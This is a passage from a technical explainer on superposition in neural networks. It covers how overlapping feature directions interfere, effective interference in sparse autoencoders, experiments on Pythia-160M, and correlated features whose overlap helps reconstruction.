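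Thresholds help much less with simultaneous interference. Take two on/off features with a cosine of 0.6. The reading of feature 1 is 1 when it is active alone, 0.6 when only feature 2 is active, and 1.6 when both are. A ReLU neuron can remove the false reading by subtracting 0.6, then multiply the result by 2.5 to restore the correct reading to 1. But when both features are active, this gives (1.6 − 0.6) × 2.5 = 2.5. The correction for alternating interference has increased the simultaneous error from 0.6 to 1.5. To be correct in all cases, the neuron would have to respond equally to 1 and 1.6 but not at all to 0.6, which a ReLU cannot do.

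A network can also use other information to reject false readings. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. The two contexts almost never occur together, so the network can determine which meaning applies if it represents the context as a separate feature. This works even if a neuron's two features share exactly the same direction, in which case no threshold could distinguish them.

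### When only one of the two activations is strong

The co-activation constraint forbids a large overlap only if both activations exceed the level τ on the same input. Consider two features with a cosine of 0.3 and activations of 10 and 1. Their readings are

10 + 0.3 × 1 = 10.3 and 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.0.

The strong feature's reading is 3% too high and the weak feature's is 300% too high. The constraint permits this pair when τ = 2, because the weak feature's activation is only 1.

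A threshold does not fix the problem. The table shows a JumpReLU encoder's output when both features have the threshold of 3 calculated above.

| True activations | Readings | After a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10 and 3 | 10 and 0 |
| 0 and 5 | 1.5 and 5 | 0 and 5 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.3 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 10 and 1 | 10.3 and 4 | 10.3 and 4 |

The threshold handles the first two cases correctly. In the third, it removes a weak but real activation. In the last row, the same weak activation passes the threshold only because the strong feature adds to it, and it appears at four times its true strength. Someone inspecting the inputs where feature 2 appears active would find weak examples only where feature 1 was also present, and might conclude that feature 2 has a narrower meaning than it does.

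Because the rule only forbids overlapping features from being strongly active together, it protects strong features but not weak ones. Setting τ to zero protects weak features too, by forbidding any co-activation of overlapping features, but it excludes many more pairs.

An encoder that selects the strongest latent and subtracts its contribution reads the weak feature much more accurately. It assigns 10.3 to the strong feature, which leaves a reading of 4.0 − 0.3 × 10.3 = 0.91 for the weak one. In general, if the encoder selects the right feature first, the second reading is 1 − c² times its true value, however strong the first feature is. The loss is only 9% at a cosine of 0.3, so there is little need to ban co-activation for such an encoder, but it rises to 81% at a cosine of 0.9, where the ban becomes important again.

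### The toy models of 2022

Much of the current thinking about overlap and co-activation comes from small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on artificial data in 2022. Each input was a list of feature values. Each value was zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list x into a shorter vector h = Wx and reconstructed it as

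x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions, and the model also uses them to read the features. The bias b can act as a threshold. Training minimized the squared reconstruction error, with more weight on the more important features.

With five features and two dimensions, the network represented more features as sparsity increased. When the features were usually active, it represented the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

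The loss function explains the preference for opposite directions. For very sparse data, most of the loss that depends on the overlaps comes from inputs with a single active feature, where all interference is alternating. If feature i is active at strength xᵢ, it causes an error on feature j of

ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ)².

This is zero if the inner product is negative and the bias is not positive. A negative bias can also cancel a small positive inner product.

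In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, so an active feature produces false readings of its two neighbours. Removing these completely while still reading a full-strength feature as 1 would require vectors with a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45. The network would then output 0.28 for a feature value of 0.5 and zero for any value below 0.31. Elhage and colleagues found only a slight negative bias and slightly longer vectors, which suggests that training balanced false readings against the loss of weak activations.

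In larger models, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, opposite pairs were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity, but triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons also appeared. Many of these groups lay in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so their features interfered only with others in the same group. Elhage and colleagues warned that this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly specific to their toy model.

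Those features were independent. In further experiments, Elhage and colleagues controlled which features occurred together:

- **Never together.** The network gave two features that were never active on the same input opposite directions.
- **Always together.** With two such pairs in two dimensions, the network made the two features of each pair orthogonal. With two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, each set formed a nearly orthogonal basis, and the overlap was between the sets.
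- **Always together, with too little room.** With three pairs in two dimensions, the features of each pair ended up side by side. As the features became more frequent, pairs merged into a single direction that represented their sum. No pair merged when features were active on up to about 5% of inputs, and all three had merged at about 25%.

The first two results are consistent with the co-activation constraint. The third violates it, because the two features with the closest directions are always active together.

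### What later work changed

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, repeated the test with larger groups. Their data had two sets of 100 features, and each input activated two random features from only one of the sets. Inner products between features from different sets varied more than those between features from the same set, and some of the cross-set inner products were very large and negative. This agrees with the earlier result for pairs, though they describe their experiments as very preliminary.

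They also found less regular geometry. Features active on a quarter of inputs formed the familiar pentagons, but those active on only 0.1% formed no clean shape, although their inner products stayed below a definite ceiling. A negative bias would explain this ceiling, because it makes any positive overlap up to a certain size harmless, which leaves no reason to reduce it further.

*Spectral Superposition (2026)* gives a theoretical explanation for the orthogonal groups. It proves that features must separate into orthogonal subspaces under certain assumptions about how fully they use the available dimensions. Within each subspace, the feature directions cover all the dimensions evenly. The result applies to toy models and doesn't establish that language models arrange their features this way.

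Sparsity is only part of the explanation for superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a related toy model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022), with independent features centred on zero and a quadratic loss. In this model, sharing dimensions can help only if a feature's kurtosis, its average fourth power divided by the square of its average second power, is greater than 3. For a feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p and otherwise 0, the kurtosis is 1/p, so p must be below one third. Other distributions have different limits, and a different loss could change the rule.

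Independent features can also end up in the same direction instead of opposite ones if they are active often enough. Shi and colleagues report a calculation by Tom McGrath showing that this can be the best solution for two equally important features in one dimension, in a network without a bias. The network then cannot distinguish the two features, but it can estimate their sum. If their directions were opposite, the features would cancel each other on too many inputs.

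*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation (2026)* trained SAEs on a toy model that contained pairs of features with nearly opposite directions (cosines of about −0.9998). An SAE often learned one latent for a pair's shared axis. Because latent activations cannot be negative, that latent fired for one feature and never for the other, but a comparison of directions that ignored the sign counted both as recovered. Every "recovered" feature for which removing the latent had no effect came from one of five such pairs in two SAEs.

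*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* allows latents to have negative activations. In its synthetic data, exactly one feature of each opposite pair could be active at a time. An ordinary SAE needs two latents for each pair, but a signed latent can represent one feature with positive activations and the other with negative ones. This works only if the features are mutually exclusive, because a single number cannot represent two simultaneous activations.

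*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry (2026)* shows that overlap between correlated features can improve reconstruction, so it can make sense to place their directions side by side even when other arrangements are possible.

### Sparse, exclusive and uncorrelated features

Discussions of superposition often use three conditions interchangeably:

- **Sparsity:** few features are active on any one input.
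- **Exclusivity:** two specified features are never active together.
- **Zero correlation:** the activation of one feature does not tend to rise or fall with that of the other.

None of them guarantees either of the others. The table gives examples for pairs of on/off features.

| Pair | Each active | Both active | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, rare | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Never together, rare | 1% | 0% | −0.01 |
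| Always together, rare | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Independent, common | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Exactly one always active | 50% | 0% | −1 |

The third pair is as sparse as the first two, but whenever one of its features is active, the other is too. The features in the fourth pair are uncorrelated but still active together on a quarter of inputs. The features in the last pair are never active together, but they aren't sparse, and a thousand such pairs would produce a thousand active features on every input.

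Sparsity limits how many features contribute to the error on a reading. Exclusivity between two features removes simultaneous interference between them but does not affect interference from other features. Zero correlation means that the variances of the separate contributions add, so the errors do not systematically reinforce or cancel one another, but the features may still often be active together.

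Interference can be constant even when every pair of features is rarely active together. Suppose that a dictionary has 65,536 independent features, all equally frequent, with 70 active on an average token. A given pair is active together on only about one token in 880,000, but each active feature always has roughly 70 others active beside it. Rare co-activation is therefore enough to limit interference only if each feature overlaps substantially with few others. If a feature has ten such partners, at least one of them is active on about 1% of the tokens where the feature itself is. In the toy models, features overlapped with few others because they were in small separate groups.

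The first two rows of the table also show that correlation is a poor test of exclusivity. Two exclusive features that are each active with probability p have a correlation of −p/(1 − p). When p is small, this is close to zero, which is the correlation between independent features.

Estimating how often two features co-activate by counting requires a lot of data. Two independent features that are each active on 1% of tokens co-activate on average once in 10,000 tokens, so a sample of 30,000 tokens still has a 5% chance of containing no co-activation. If each feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, reducing that chance to 5% requires 3 million tokens. A pair that never co-activates in ordinary text may still do so on inputs designed to produce unusual combinations. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition (2025)* investigates this possibility.

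## Measuring overlap and co-activation together

Measuring how much two features interfere requires both their cosine similarity and how often they co-activate. Costa and Tolooshams' effective interference combines these with activation strength into one number for each pair.

### Effective interference

For two latents i and j whose decoder directions have length one, effective interference is

I(i, j) = cos(i, j) × (average of zᵢzⱼ over all inputs).

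The product zᵢzⱼ is zero unless both latents are active, so the average splits into two factors:

I(i, j) = cos(i, j) × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

Here πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which both latents are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the mean of zᵢzⱼ on those inputs. The factors are worth keeping separate because very different pairs of latents can have the same total.

| Pair | Cosine | Both active | Activations when both are active | Effective interference |
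|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and weak | 0.2 | 1% of tokens | 1 and 1 | 0.2 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.002 |
| Rare and strong | 0.2 | 0.01% of tokens | 10 and 10 | 0.2 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.002 |

In the frequent pair, each reading is off by 0.2 on one token in a hundred. In the rare pair, it is off by 2 on one token in ten thousand. The average squared error from co-activation is 0.0004 for both pairs. But with a tolerance ε of 0.1 and a strength level τ of 5, only the rare pair violates the co-activation constraint.

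A low average therefore does not show that a pair satisfies the constraint. Suppose two latents have a cosine of 0.9 and are both active at 10 on one token in a million. Their effective interference is 0.00009, less than a twentieth of the totals in the table, but on that token both readings are 19 instead of 10.

The product also doesn't show how unevenly the error is distributed between the two features. Activations of 10 and 1 have the same product as two activations of 3.16. At a cosine of 0.3, both readings for the equal pair are 30% too high, while the unequal pair has errors of 3% and 300%, as in the earlier example.

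### Why "constructive" does not mean beneficial

The definition comes from the squared length of the SAE's reconstruction. If only latents 1 and 2 are active, this is

z₁² + z₂² + 2 cos(1, 2) z₁z₂.

If two latents have activations of 10 and 1 and their directions have a cosine of 0.3, the squared length of the reconstruction is 100 + 1 + 6 = 107. It would be 95 if the cosine were −0.3. Averaged over inputs, this squared length, or energy, equals the sum of the latents' individual contributions plus twice the sum of effective interference over all pairs.

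Costa and Tolooshams call interference constructive when it adds to this energy and destructive when it subtracts from it. In most SAEs, activations can't be negative, so the interference has the same sign as the cosine between the feature directions.

The sign of the interference doesn't show whether the overlap helps the reconstruction. Suppose the activation vector is 10d₁ + d₂, again with a cosine of 0.3 between d₁ and d₂. An SAE that outputs 10 and 1 reconstructs the vector perfectly, and the overlap adds 6 to the energy. If the SAE instead outputs the vector's inner products with d₁ and d₂, which are 10.3 and 4.0, the overlap adds about four times as much energy, 24.7, but the squared error is 9.6. The squared error also depends on how well the reconstruction lines up with the original vector, which effective interference doesn't measure.

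*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* uses "constructive interference" differently, to mean interference that brings a feature's reconstruction closer to its true value.

### Why tied weights make co-active directions orthogonal

How an SAE handles overlap depends on what its encoder can adjust. In the most restricted case, the encoder uses the same direction for each latent as the decoder (tied weights), every direction has length one, and there is no bias. Suppose an input has a given set of active latents, and their activations reconstruct it as well as that set allows.

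1. The encoder sets each active latent to its plain reading, so zᵢ = dᵢ · x.
2. The remaining error x − x̂ is orthogonal to every active direction. If it were not, a small change to one activation would reduce it. Therefore dᵢ · x = dᵢ · x̂.
3. The reconstruction is the sum of the active latents' contributions, so dᵢ · x̂ = zᵢ + Σ cos(i, j) zⱼ, summed over the other active latents.
4. Combining these equations gives Σ cos(i, j) zⱼ = 0 for every active latent i.

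The interference on each active latent's reading must be zero. With two active latents, this means cos(1, 2) × z₂ = 0, and since z₂ is positive, the directions must be orthogonal.

With four or more active latents, positive and negative terms can cancel. For example, four equally active latents satisfy the equations if each has a cosine of 0.3 with one of the others, −0.3 with another and 0 with the third. But the terms cancel only for particular combinations of activations. If the activations vary in enough independent ways across inputs with the same active latents, the cosine between every pair of those latents must be zero.

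The argument applies only to latents in the active set, so two latents that are never active together can have any cosine. In its ideal form, this SAE would satisfy the strictest version of the co-activation constraint, with ε and τ both zero, even though its loss has no co-activation term. A large dictionary can only approximate this. If every pair of latents were active together at least occasionally, all the directions would have to be mutually orthogonal, which is impossible because there are more directions than dimensions.

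Costa and Tolooshams also work out how training approaches this state when exactly two latents are active. Ignoring smaller terms, a gradient step of size η multiplies their cosine by

1 − 2η‖zᵢdᵢ − zⱼdⱼ‖².

For readings of 10.3 and 4.0 and a cosine of 0.3, the squared distance is about 97, so a step of 0.0001 lowers the cosine from 0.3 to about 0.294. These steps occur only on inputs that activate both latents, so they are most frequent for pairs that often co-activate. Inputs that activate only one latent can also change the angle, but the formula does not cover them.

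### Bias and encoder gain

An SAE with some other way of correcting its readings has less need for orthogonal directions. One option is to give each latent a bias, a constant added to its reading. The best bias cancels the average interference that the latent receives while it is active:

bᵢ = −Σ cos(i, j) × (average of zⱼ when i is active).

Another option is an encoder gain, which multiplies the latent's whole reading. The best gain is the latent's average activation divided by the sum of that activation and the average interference.

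Suppose latent 2 should have an activation of 5 and has a cosine of 0.3 with latent 1. Latent 1 is at 10 on half of the inputs where latent 2 is active, and at 0 on the other half. The average interference on latent 2 is then 1.5, which gives a bias of −1.5 or a gain of 5/6.5 = 0.77.

| Encoder for latent 2 | Reading when latent 1 is at 10 | Reading when latent 1 is at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.0 | 5.0 |
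| With bias | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| With gain | 6.2 | 3.8 |

Both corrections bring the average reading to 5, but every individual reading is wrong, including those on inputs where latent 1 is absent, which were right before the correction. A bias would be exact if the interference were the same whenever latent 2 was active, and a gain would be exact if the interference were always the same fraction of latent 2's activation. If the interference is negative, the correction is instead a positive bias or a gain above 1.

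Shorter decoder directions can have a similar effect. If a tied SAE's directions are not fixed at length one, training is guaranteed to shrink a positive cosine c between two directions only if their squared lengths sum to more than 2/(1 + c). For a cosine of 0.3, this threshold is about 1.54. Two directions of length one exceed it, with a total of 2, but shorter directions can fall below it and may stay aligned.

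### Separate encoder directions

The remaining option is to let the encoder read each latent along a direction different from the one the decoder writes. In the running example, d₁ and d₂ have a cosine of 0.3, the true activations are 10 and 1, and the plain readings are 10.3 and 4.0. Now let the encoder use

w₁ = (d₁ − 0.3d₂)/0.91 and w₂ = (d₂ − 0.3d₁)/0.91,

where 0.91 is 1 − 0.3². The readings become

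w₁ · x = (10.3 − 0.3 × 4.0)/0.91 = 10

w₂ · x = (4.0 − 0.3 × 10.3)/0.91 = 1.

Both are exact, and would be for any other activations of these two latents. The vectors w₁ and w₂ are called dual directions. Each has an inner product of 1 with its own latent's decoder direction and 0 with the other's, like the probe vectors of Garg and colleagues. At this cosine the dual directions have length 1.05, so they amplify random noise by only 5%. At a cosine of 0.9, their length would be 2.3, and they would amplify noise by that factor.

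Dual directions depend on which latents are active. Suppose three latents share a plane, with at most two active at once:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.3, 0.954), d₃ = (0.3, −0.954).

An encoder direction for latent 1 needs an inner product of 1 with d₁, so it must have the form (1, t). Its response to latent 2 is 0.3 + 0.954t and its response to latent 3 is 0.3 − 0.954t, which sum to 0.6 for every t. Choosing t = −0.314 removes the interference from latent 2 but doubles the interference from latent 3, from 0.3 to 0.6. The dual direction for one active set therefore doesn't remove the interference in the other, and an SAE has only one encoder direction per latent.

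If latent 1 co-activates mostly with latent 2, a t close to −0.314 gives the smallest average error. Costa and Tolooshams therefore predict that encoders will respond least to the latents that co-activate with their own latent most often and most strongly, even where the decoder directions overlap. Extra dimensions make these compromises easier but do not remove the conflict. In 768 dimensions, an encoder direction can have freely chosen inner products with at most 768 linearly independent decoder directions, and a latent may co-activate with thousands of others.

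In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a general version of this limit. Their proof covers cases with more features than dimensions, where any combination of up to K features can be active and K is at least 2. Even when the activation vector contains enough information to recover every combination, an encoder with one linear step and a fixed nonlinearity gets some of them wrong. This happens because the encoder computes all its values before the nonlinearity from the same low-dimensional vector, so they cannot vary independently.

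The shortfall is called the amortisation gap, because the encoder spreads (amortises) the work of finding good activations over all inputs. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes a trade-off in which one quick pass replaces a separate optimization for each input but may not find the best sparse code. The theorem requires success on every combination, so the gap can be much smaller on the combinations that occur in text. The gap still seems to matter in practice. On activations from GPT-2, an older language model, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt found that encoders with more layers could produce more interpretable features than the standard one-step encoder.

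### Experiments on Pythia-160M

Costa and Tolooshams tested their predictions on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, which have 768 dimensions. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with a target of 40 active per token, and trained on 200 million tokens. They used JumpReLU SAEs and three other families:

- **TopK** keeps the 40 largest readings on each token.
- **BatchTopK** keeps the largest readings across a whole batch of tokens, for an average of 40 per token.
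- **Matryoshka** trains nested groups of latents, so that the first few hundred have to reconstruct the input reasonably well by themselves.

With 40 active latents, each token has 40 × 39/2 = 780 co-active pairs out of about 134 million possible ones, so an average pair co-activates on about 6 tokens in a million. This is about 1,160 times during training and 12 times in the 2 million tokens that Costa and Tolooshams held out for evaluation. Individual pairs can co-activate far more or less often. Effective interference is therefore hard to estimate for a single typical pair, but totals over the whole dictionary are much more reliable because they include all 780 pairs on every token.

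In the tied SAEs, the squared cosines summed over the whole dictionary rose during training, while squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Training reduced the interactions that occur on real text without making the dictionary more orthogonal overall. Effective interference could fall because of changes in which latents fire together and how strongly, with no change in the angles. The final dictionaries give more direct evidence about the angles, because the pairs that co-activated most often and most strongly had cosines concentrated near zero, with some shifted to negative values. This matches the prediction, although the derivation assumed two active latents and plain gradient steps, while these SAEs had about 40 active latents and were trained with Adam, a more elaborate algorithm.

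**Bias and gain.** With either correction available, some strongly co-active pairs kept positive cosines. The learned biases and gains were close to the values the formulas predict. For biases, the average discrepancy was 0.04–0.05 in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs and 0.11–0.14 in the other two families. The formulas assume that activations are optimal for the active set, which was only approximately true in these SAEs.

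**Separate encoder directions.** Here the decoder directions of strongly co-active pairs clearly tended to have positive cosines. But the inner products between one latent's encoder direction and the other's decoder direction stayed close to zero, as the dual directions require, so the encoder mostly kept the overlap out of the readings. Because these are distributions over many pairs, they do not show that the encoder was exactly dual on any particular active set.

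Constructive and destructive interference together amounted to 40–50% of reconstruction energy in these SAEs, but they partly cancelled, leaving a net contribution of 15–25%. For instance, a total of 45% with a net of 20% would mean that positive overlaps added 32.5% and negative ones removed 12.5%. Because of this cancellation, the net contribution can be near zero even when there is substantial interference. The tied SAEs had a smaller net contribution partly because sizable positive and negative terms cancelled, especially in the JumpReLU SAE.

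The cost of restricting the encoder appears in the reconstruction error, given here as the percentage of variance that the SAE fails to explain.

| Encoder | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 11.8 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| Tied, with bias | 8.6 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| Tied, with gain | 9.1 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Tied, with both | 8.5 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Separate directions | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

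Adding only a bias to the tied encoder closes between 82% and 98% of the gap between it and the encoder with separate directions. The bias adds 16,384 parameters, compared with 12.6 million for separate directions. With separate directions, 17.6% of latents in the JumpReLU SAE and 0.5% in the TopK SAE never fired on the held-out tokens, compared with almost none in the tied versions. Most of these figures come from a single training run each, so the smallest differences in the table may be noise.

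The broad pattern also appeared on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, where the tied SAEs again had the least interference. Public SAEs from the SAEBench benchmark, trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, generally had more effective interference than the experiment's own SAEs with separate directions. The public SAEs differ in several training details and exist only with separate directions, so they cannot show what caused the difference.

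Costa and Tolooshams also varied the size of the TopK SAEs. Doubling the number of active latents should roughly quadruple the average co-activation frequency, and doubling the dictionary size should cut it to about a quarter. The measured frequencies closely matched these predictions. Net interference showed no consistent trend, partly because co-active latents had weaker activations when there were more of them.

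### Encoder and decoder directions in other SAEs

If encoders approximate dual directions, a latent's encoder direction should differ from its decoder direction, and differ more when the latent overlaps heavily with others. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured this in an SAE trained on embeddings of machine learning abstracts. The average cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was 0.57, an angle of about 55 degrees. As expected, the cosine was slightly lower for latents with a close neighbour in the dictionary.

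Many other SAEs have a similar mismatch. Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of them in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and found median angles of 24 to 50 degrees, depending on the SAE family. These angles are larger than a single active set would require. For example, if a latent in 768 dimensions is active with 39 random directions, its dual direction is only about 13 degrees from its decoder direction.

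The rest of the angle could come from structured overlap or from compromises between many active sets, but it could also have nothing to do with interference. Zhang and Wang point out that an encoder direction must be nearly orthogonal to typical inputs to keep its latent off most of the time. So a large angle is weaker evidence for dual directions than the near-zero inner products in the Pythia-160M experiments.

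One pair of latents in a larger SAE on the same layer of Pythia-160M illustrates the separation. The cosine between their decoder directions is 0.74, but the cosine between their encoder directions is only 0.21. One latent fires in phrases with an article and the other in phrases with a possessive. When Zhang and Wang added either decoder direction to the model's activations in phrases such as "The committee's primary", the model's score for "aim" as the next word rose. The average increase was 0.47 higher than for unrelated control directions. The two latents appear to detect different contexts but write similar content into the model's activations.

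Zhang and Wang also checked how often such closely aligned latents fire together. They compared pairs whose decoder directions have a cosine of at least 0.7 to pairs with a cosine below 0.3, and matched the two groups on how often their latents fire.

| How the two latents fire | Cosine of at least 0.7 | Cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on different tokens | 21.6% | 80.0% |
| Mostly on the same tokens | 27.4% | 2.1% |
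| One mostly within the other's tokens | 16.1% | 1.2% |
| Partial overlap | 34.9% | 16.7% |

Only about a fifth of the closely aligned pairs nearly satisfy the co-activation constraint. In one of them, from another Pythia-160M SAE, one latent fires on "they" and the other on "he" and "she". Their cosine is 0.76, and they never fired on the same token in a fresh sample of text. But aligned latents were much more likely than unaligned ones to fire together, the opposite of what the constraint requires. The figures cover only latents that fired at least 20 times, so they may not apply to latents that fire very rarely.

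### Limits of the measure

The four accounts of how an SAE accommodates overlap all assume a fixed set of active latents. But changing a direction, bias or gain can also change which latents are active, and the theory does not predict those changes. The theory also assumes the activations are optimal for each input, which may be less accurate on text unlike the training data.

Effective interference also depends on how the dictionary divides content among latents. Suppose two identical copies, each with an activation of 5, replace one latent with an activation of 10. The reconstruction is unchanged, with a squared length of 100, but each copy contributes only 25, and the other 50 counts as constructive interference. More than a quarter of the closely aligned pairs in the table above fire on mostly the same tokens, so some of the constructive interference in trained SAEs may come from such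 near-duplicates. Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role, also changes the totals.

The division also varies between training runs. Costa and Tolooshams trained some of the SAEs three times with different random starting points and token orders. The overall trends were stable, but many latents had no close match in another run. In the JumpReLU SAEs, 61% of latents had a counterpart in another run with a cosine above 0.7, compared with only 16% in the Matryoshka SAEs. The interference between two particular latents may therefore be specific to one SAE.

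A low value also doesn't show that latents are interpretable or that their overlap is harmless to the language model. Testing for harm requires measuring the model's predictions. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* does this for a related quantity, the virtual weight, which is the direct effect of one token or feature on another feature or on the output. Overlap can create large virtual weights between tokens or features that never occur together. For example, in a small one-layer model, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output favoured "utions" as the next token, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

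The researchers scored each weight by how much it changed the model's predictions on real text, and separately by whether removing it made those predictions better or worse. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.01 nats. Most of the weights with the largest effects improved the predictions, but some made them worse.

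## Correlated features whose overlap helps reconstruction

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* argues that interference between correlated features can be useful evidence, though under both constraints it counts as an error. A text that contains "December" is more likely than most to contain "Christmas". If the directions for the two words overlap, the presence of "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which makes that reading more accurate on average. Such overlap helps most between features that are often active together, which is where the co-activation constraint forbids it.

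### Interference that completes the signal

The argument starts from the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. Let fᵢ be the value of feature i and wᵢ its weight vector, which points along the feature direction but can have any length. The reconstruction of feature i is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ), summed over all j other than i.

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If wᵢ has length one, the signal already equals fᵢ, so interference can only push the reconstruction away from fᵢ. If wᵢ is shorter, the signal is smaller than fᵢ, and interference of the right size makes up the difference.

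The interference has exactly the right size in one idealized case, where the autoencoder has m dimensions and no ReLU, and the data have rank m or less. Rank m or less means that every list of feature values is a combination of at most m fixed patterns. Values here are deviations from each feature's average, which the bias handles separately.

1. The best such autoencoder projects the data onto their top m principal components, the m mutually orthogonal patterns that account for the most variance.
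2. The data contain no other patterns, so the projection leaves them unchanged and every reconstruction equals fᵢ.
3. Subtracting the signal ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ leaves an interference of (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ.

The interference on each feature is therefore a fixed fraction of that feature's own value.

For example, suppose twelve features, one per month, follow the time of year θ. Month k has the value cos(θ − 30°k), which is highest in that month and lowest half a year away. All twelve values depend only on cos θ and sin θ, so two dimensions are enough to represent them. The best weight vectors are spaced 30 degrees apart on a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6. Each month's own signal supplies one sixth of its reconstructed value, and the other eleven months supply the rest. The vectors for neighbouring months have a cosine similarity of 0.87, and their values rise and fall together. This arrangement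 reconstructs every value exactly, even though it badly violates both constraints.

The same effect helps explain why shorter directions can stay aligned in tied SAEs. If directions can have any length, the interference on an active latent has to equal (1 − ‖dᵢ‖²)zᵢ instead of zero.

Real data are only approximately low-rank. The variance outside the top m components causes errors, including false readings of absent features. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of these false readings, so a network can use helpful interference while filtering out the harmful kind.

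### Why weight decay favours shared directions

Weight decay, a common training method, shrinks all weights, in effect penalizing the sum of their squares. A network that relies on filtering needs a vector of length roughly 1 for each feature it represents, so its squared weights add up to about the number of features. In the low-rank solution they add up to m, because a projection onto m dimensions has m eigenvalues of 1 and the rest are 0. For the twelve months, the total is about 12 with filtering and 2 in the low-rank solution.

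This changes how to count features. Elhage and colleagues used the sum of squared weights as a rough count of the features a model represents. Liu and colleagues counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 0.5. The network reconstructs all twelve months in the circle perfectly, but each month's vector has length 0.41, so the first method gives two features and the second gives none. Both teams used their methods on independent features, which the methods suit.

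Weight decay also has a different effect when features are independent. Liu and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made their toy model represent fewer features, which reduced superposition. Independent features share no patterns, so a network can reduce its weights only by representing some features less well.

A network uses the low-rank solution for correlated features only when it has few dimensions relative to the number of features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* tested this on twelve synthetic features with cyclic correlations like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, an autoencoder with a ReLU arranged the features in the same circle as an autoencoder without one. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs of opposite directions. With twelve, it gave each feature its own orthogonal direction.

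### The bag-of-words experiments

To test the idea on real correlations, the researchers built a dataset in which they knew all the features. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out function words such as prepositions. Each sample was a list of zeros and ones recording only which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained a tied autoencoder with a ReLU to compress these lists, using about 1.6 million samples, and held out another 180,000 for validation.

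January appears more often with February and December than with August, and the other months follow the same cyclic pattern. The top two principal components of the columns for the twelve months in the raw data place the months in a circle. The weight vectors of an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions formed the same circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. "December" therefore adds to the reconstruction of "Christmas". If a text lists all twelve months, their contributions almost cancel, so the autoencoder does not wrongly reconstruct "Christmas".

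A separate linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in the months (R² = 0.98). Since no two month vectors were orthogonal, the researchers classify them as in "linear superposition", meaning that they overlap but can be recovered linearly. This is weaker evidence for helpful interference than it may seem, because the definition accepts any nonzero overlap. The months are also frequent words, to which the autoencoder can devote a lot of its capacity, and their vectors became nearly orthogonal as the number of dimensions grew.

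The word "Beatles" provides more direct evidence. On ordinary samples, the autoencoder reconstructed it and the band members' surnames with an R² above 0.5. When one of these words was the only word in the input, the R² was close to zero, so nearly all of the accuracy came from other words. Context improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the validation samples that contained it. When similar contexts occurred without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false reading.

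Most of the words that could be recovered still needed the ReLU. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover only the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 required a non-linear one. The remaining 5,405 words apparently did not reach the recovery cutoff with either decoder, even though it was only 0.5.

The geometry also depended on how tightly the autoencoder had to compress the data. At 200 dimensions, words formed distinct clusters by meaning, such as sports, proper names and verbs. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. Different groups of words lost their structure at different sizes. The months approached orthogonality at sizes where the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still had an ordered arrangement.

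Longer samples made linear recovery easier, even though they contained more active words, which should increase interference in the usual account of superposition. But longer samples also had stronger shared patterns, so it took fewer principal components to explain 95% of the variance.

Even words that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, formed clusters by meaning, so a sensible position among related words does not imply that a word is well represented. At 200 dimensions, the cluster of scientific words had separate regions for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the autoencoder could reconstruct many of these words only partially. The researchers describe the position of a poorly represented word as a best guess based on related features.

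### Circles in language models

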